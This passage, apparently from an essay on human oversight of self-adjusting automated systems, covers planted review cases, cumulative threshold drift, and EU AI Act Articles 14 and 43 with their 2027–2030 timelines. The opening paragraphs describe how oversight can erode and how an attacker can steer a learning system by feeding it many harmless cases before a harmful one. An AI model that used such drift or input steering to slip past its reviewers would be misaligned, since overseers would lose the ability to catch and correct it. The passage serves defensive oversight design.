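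Planted cases can interrupt this loop. If reviewers miss too many, the software should stop learning from their verdicts until someone finds out why. The company can also train the software only on verdicts that a second person has reached independently, though this leaves fewer cases to learn from.

Another danger is that small changes can add up unnoticed. Software allowed to move a threshold by 0.002 a day can move it from 0.7 to 0.8 in 50 days. A daily limit therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the total change from the last version a person approved. Anyone who can produce many harmless cases can also push such a system in a chosen direction, for instance by sending hundreds of innocent files to a server before sending a harmful one.

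A cautious arrangement lets the software tighten a rule by itself, within limits, but only propose loosening it. The review queue will tend to grow, so somebody has to deal with the proposals promptly. If one person approves them by the dozen, the company is approving rule changes out of habit, as it did with single actions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider is a company that develops such a system or puts its name on it. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider must build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

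As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. The article names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

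Article 14 mostly covers what people must be able to do, so a system like VioGén, in which Spanish police officers could raise a risk level but seldom did, might well satisfy much of it. The article does not require planted cases or audit samples, and it sets no procedure for changing a threshold.

The EU AI Act's *Article 43* requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Under *Recital 128*, a modification is substantial if it may affect compliance with the Act, such as a new software architecture, or if the system's purpose changes. For systems that continue to learn in use, *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. (The European Commission's page for *Article 43* still shows the wording from before this year's amendments.)

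By that standard, raising a threshold might count if it keeps overseers from detecting the problems Article 14 expects them to detect, but a small adjustment probably wouldn't. Until regulators or courts have decided some cases, a provider that expects to adjust its thresholds has good reason to describe the adjustments in its first assessment.

The exemption resembles the FDA's plans, but the outside check is weaker. The FDA reviews each planned change before authorising it. Under Article 43, providers of systems for most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III assess those systems themselves, without an independent body. A provider could write a permissive plan, and an authority might examine it only after something had gone wrong.

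As of December 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include recruitment and some police work, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The company's coding agents would probably not fall into either group.

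The Act covers systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives private companies a reason to leave the design of old systems alone. A bank or an employer may keep an outdated monitoring component it would otherwise have replaced, because a significant improvement would bring the whole system under the Act.
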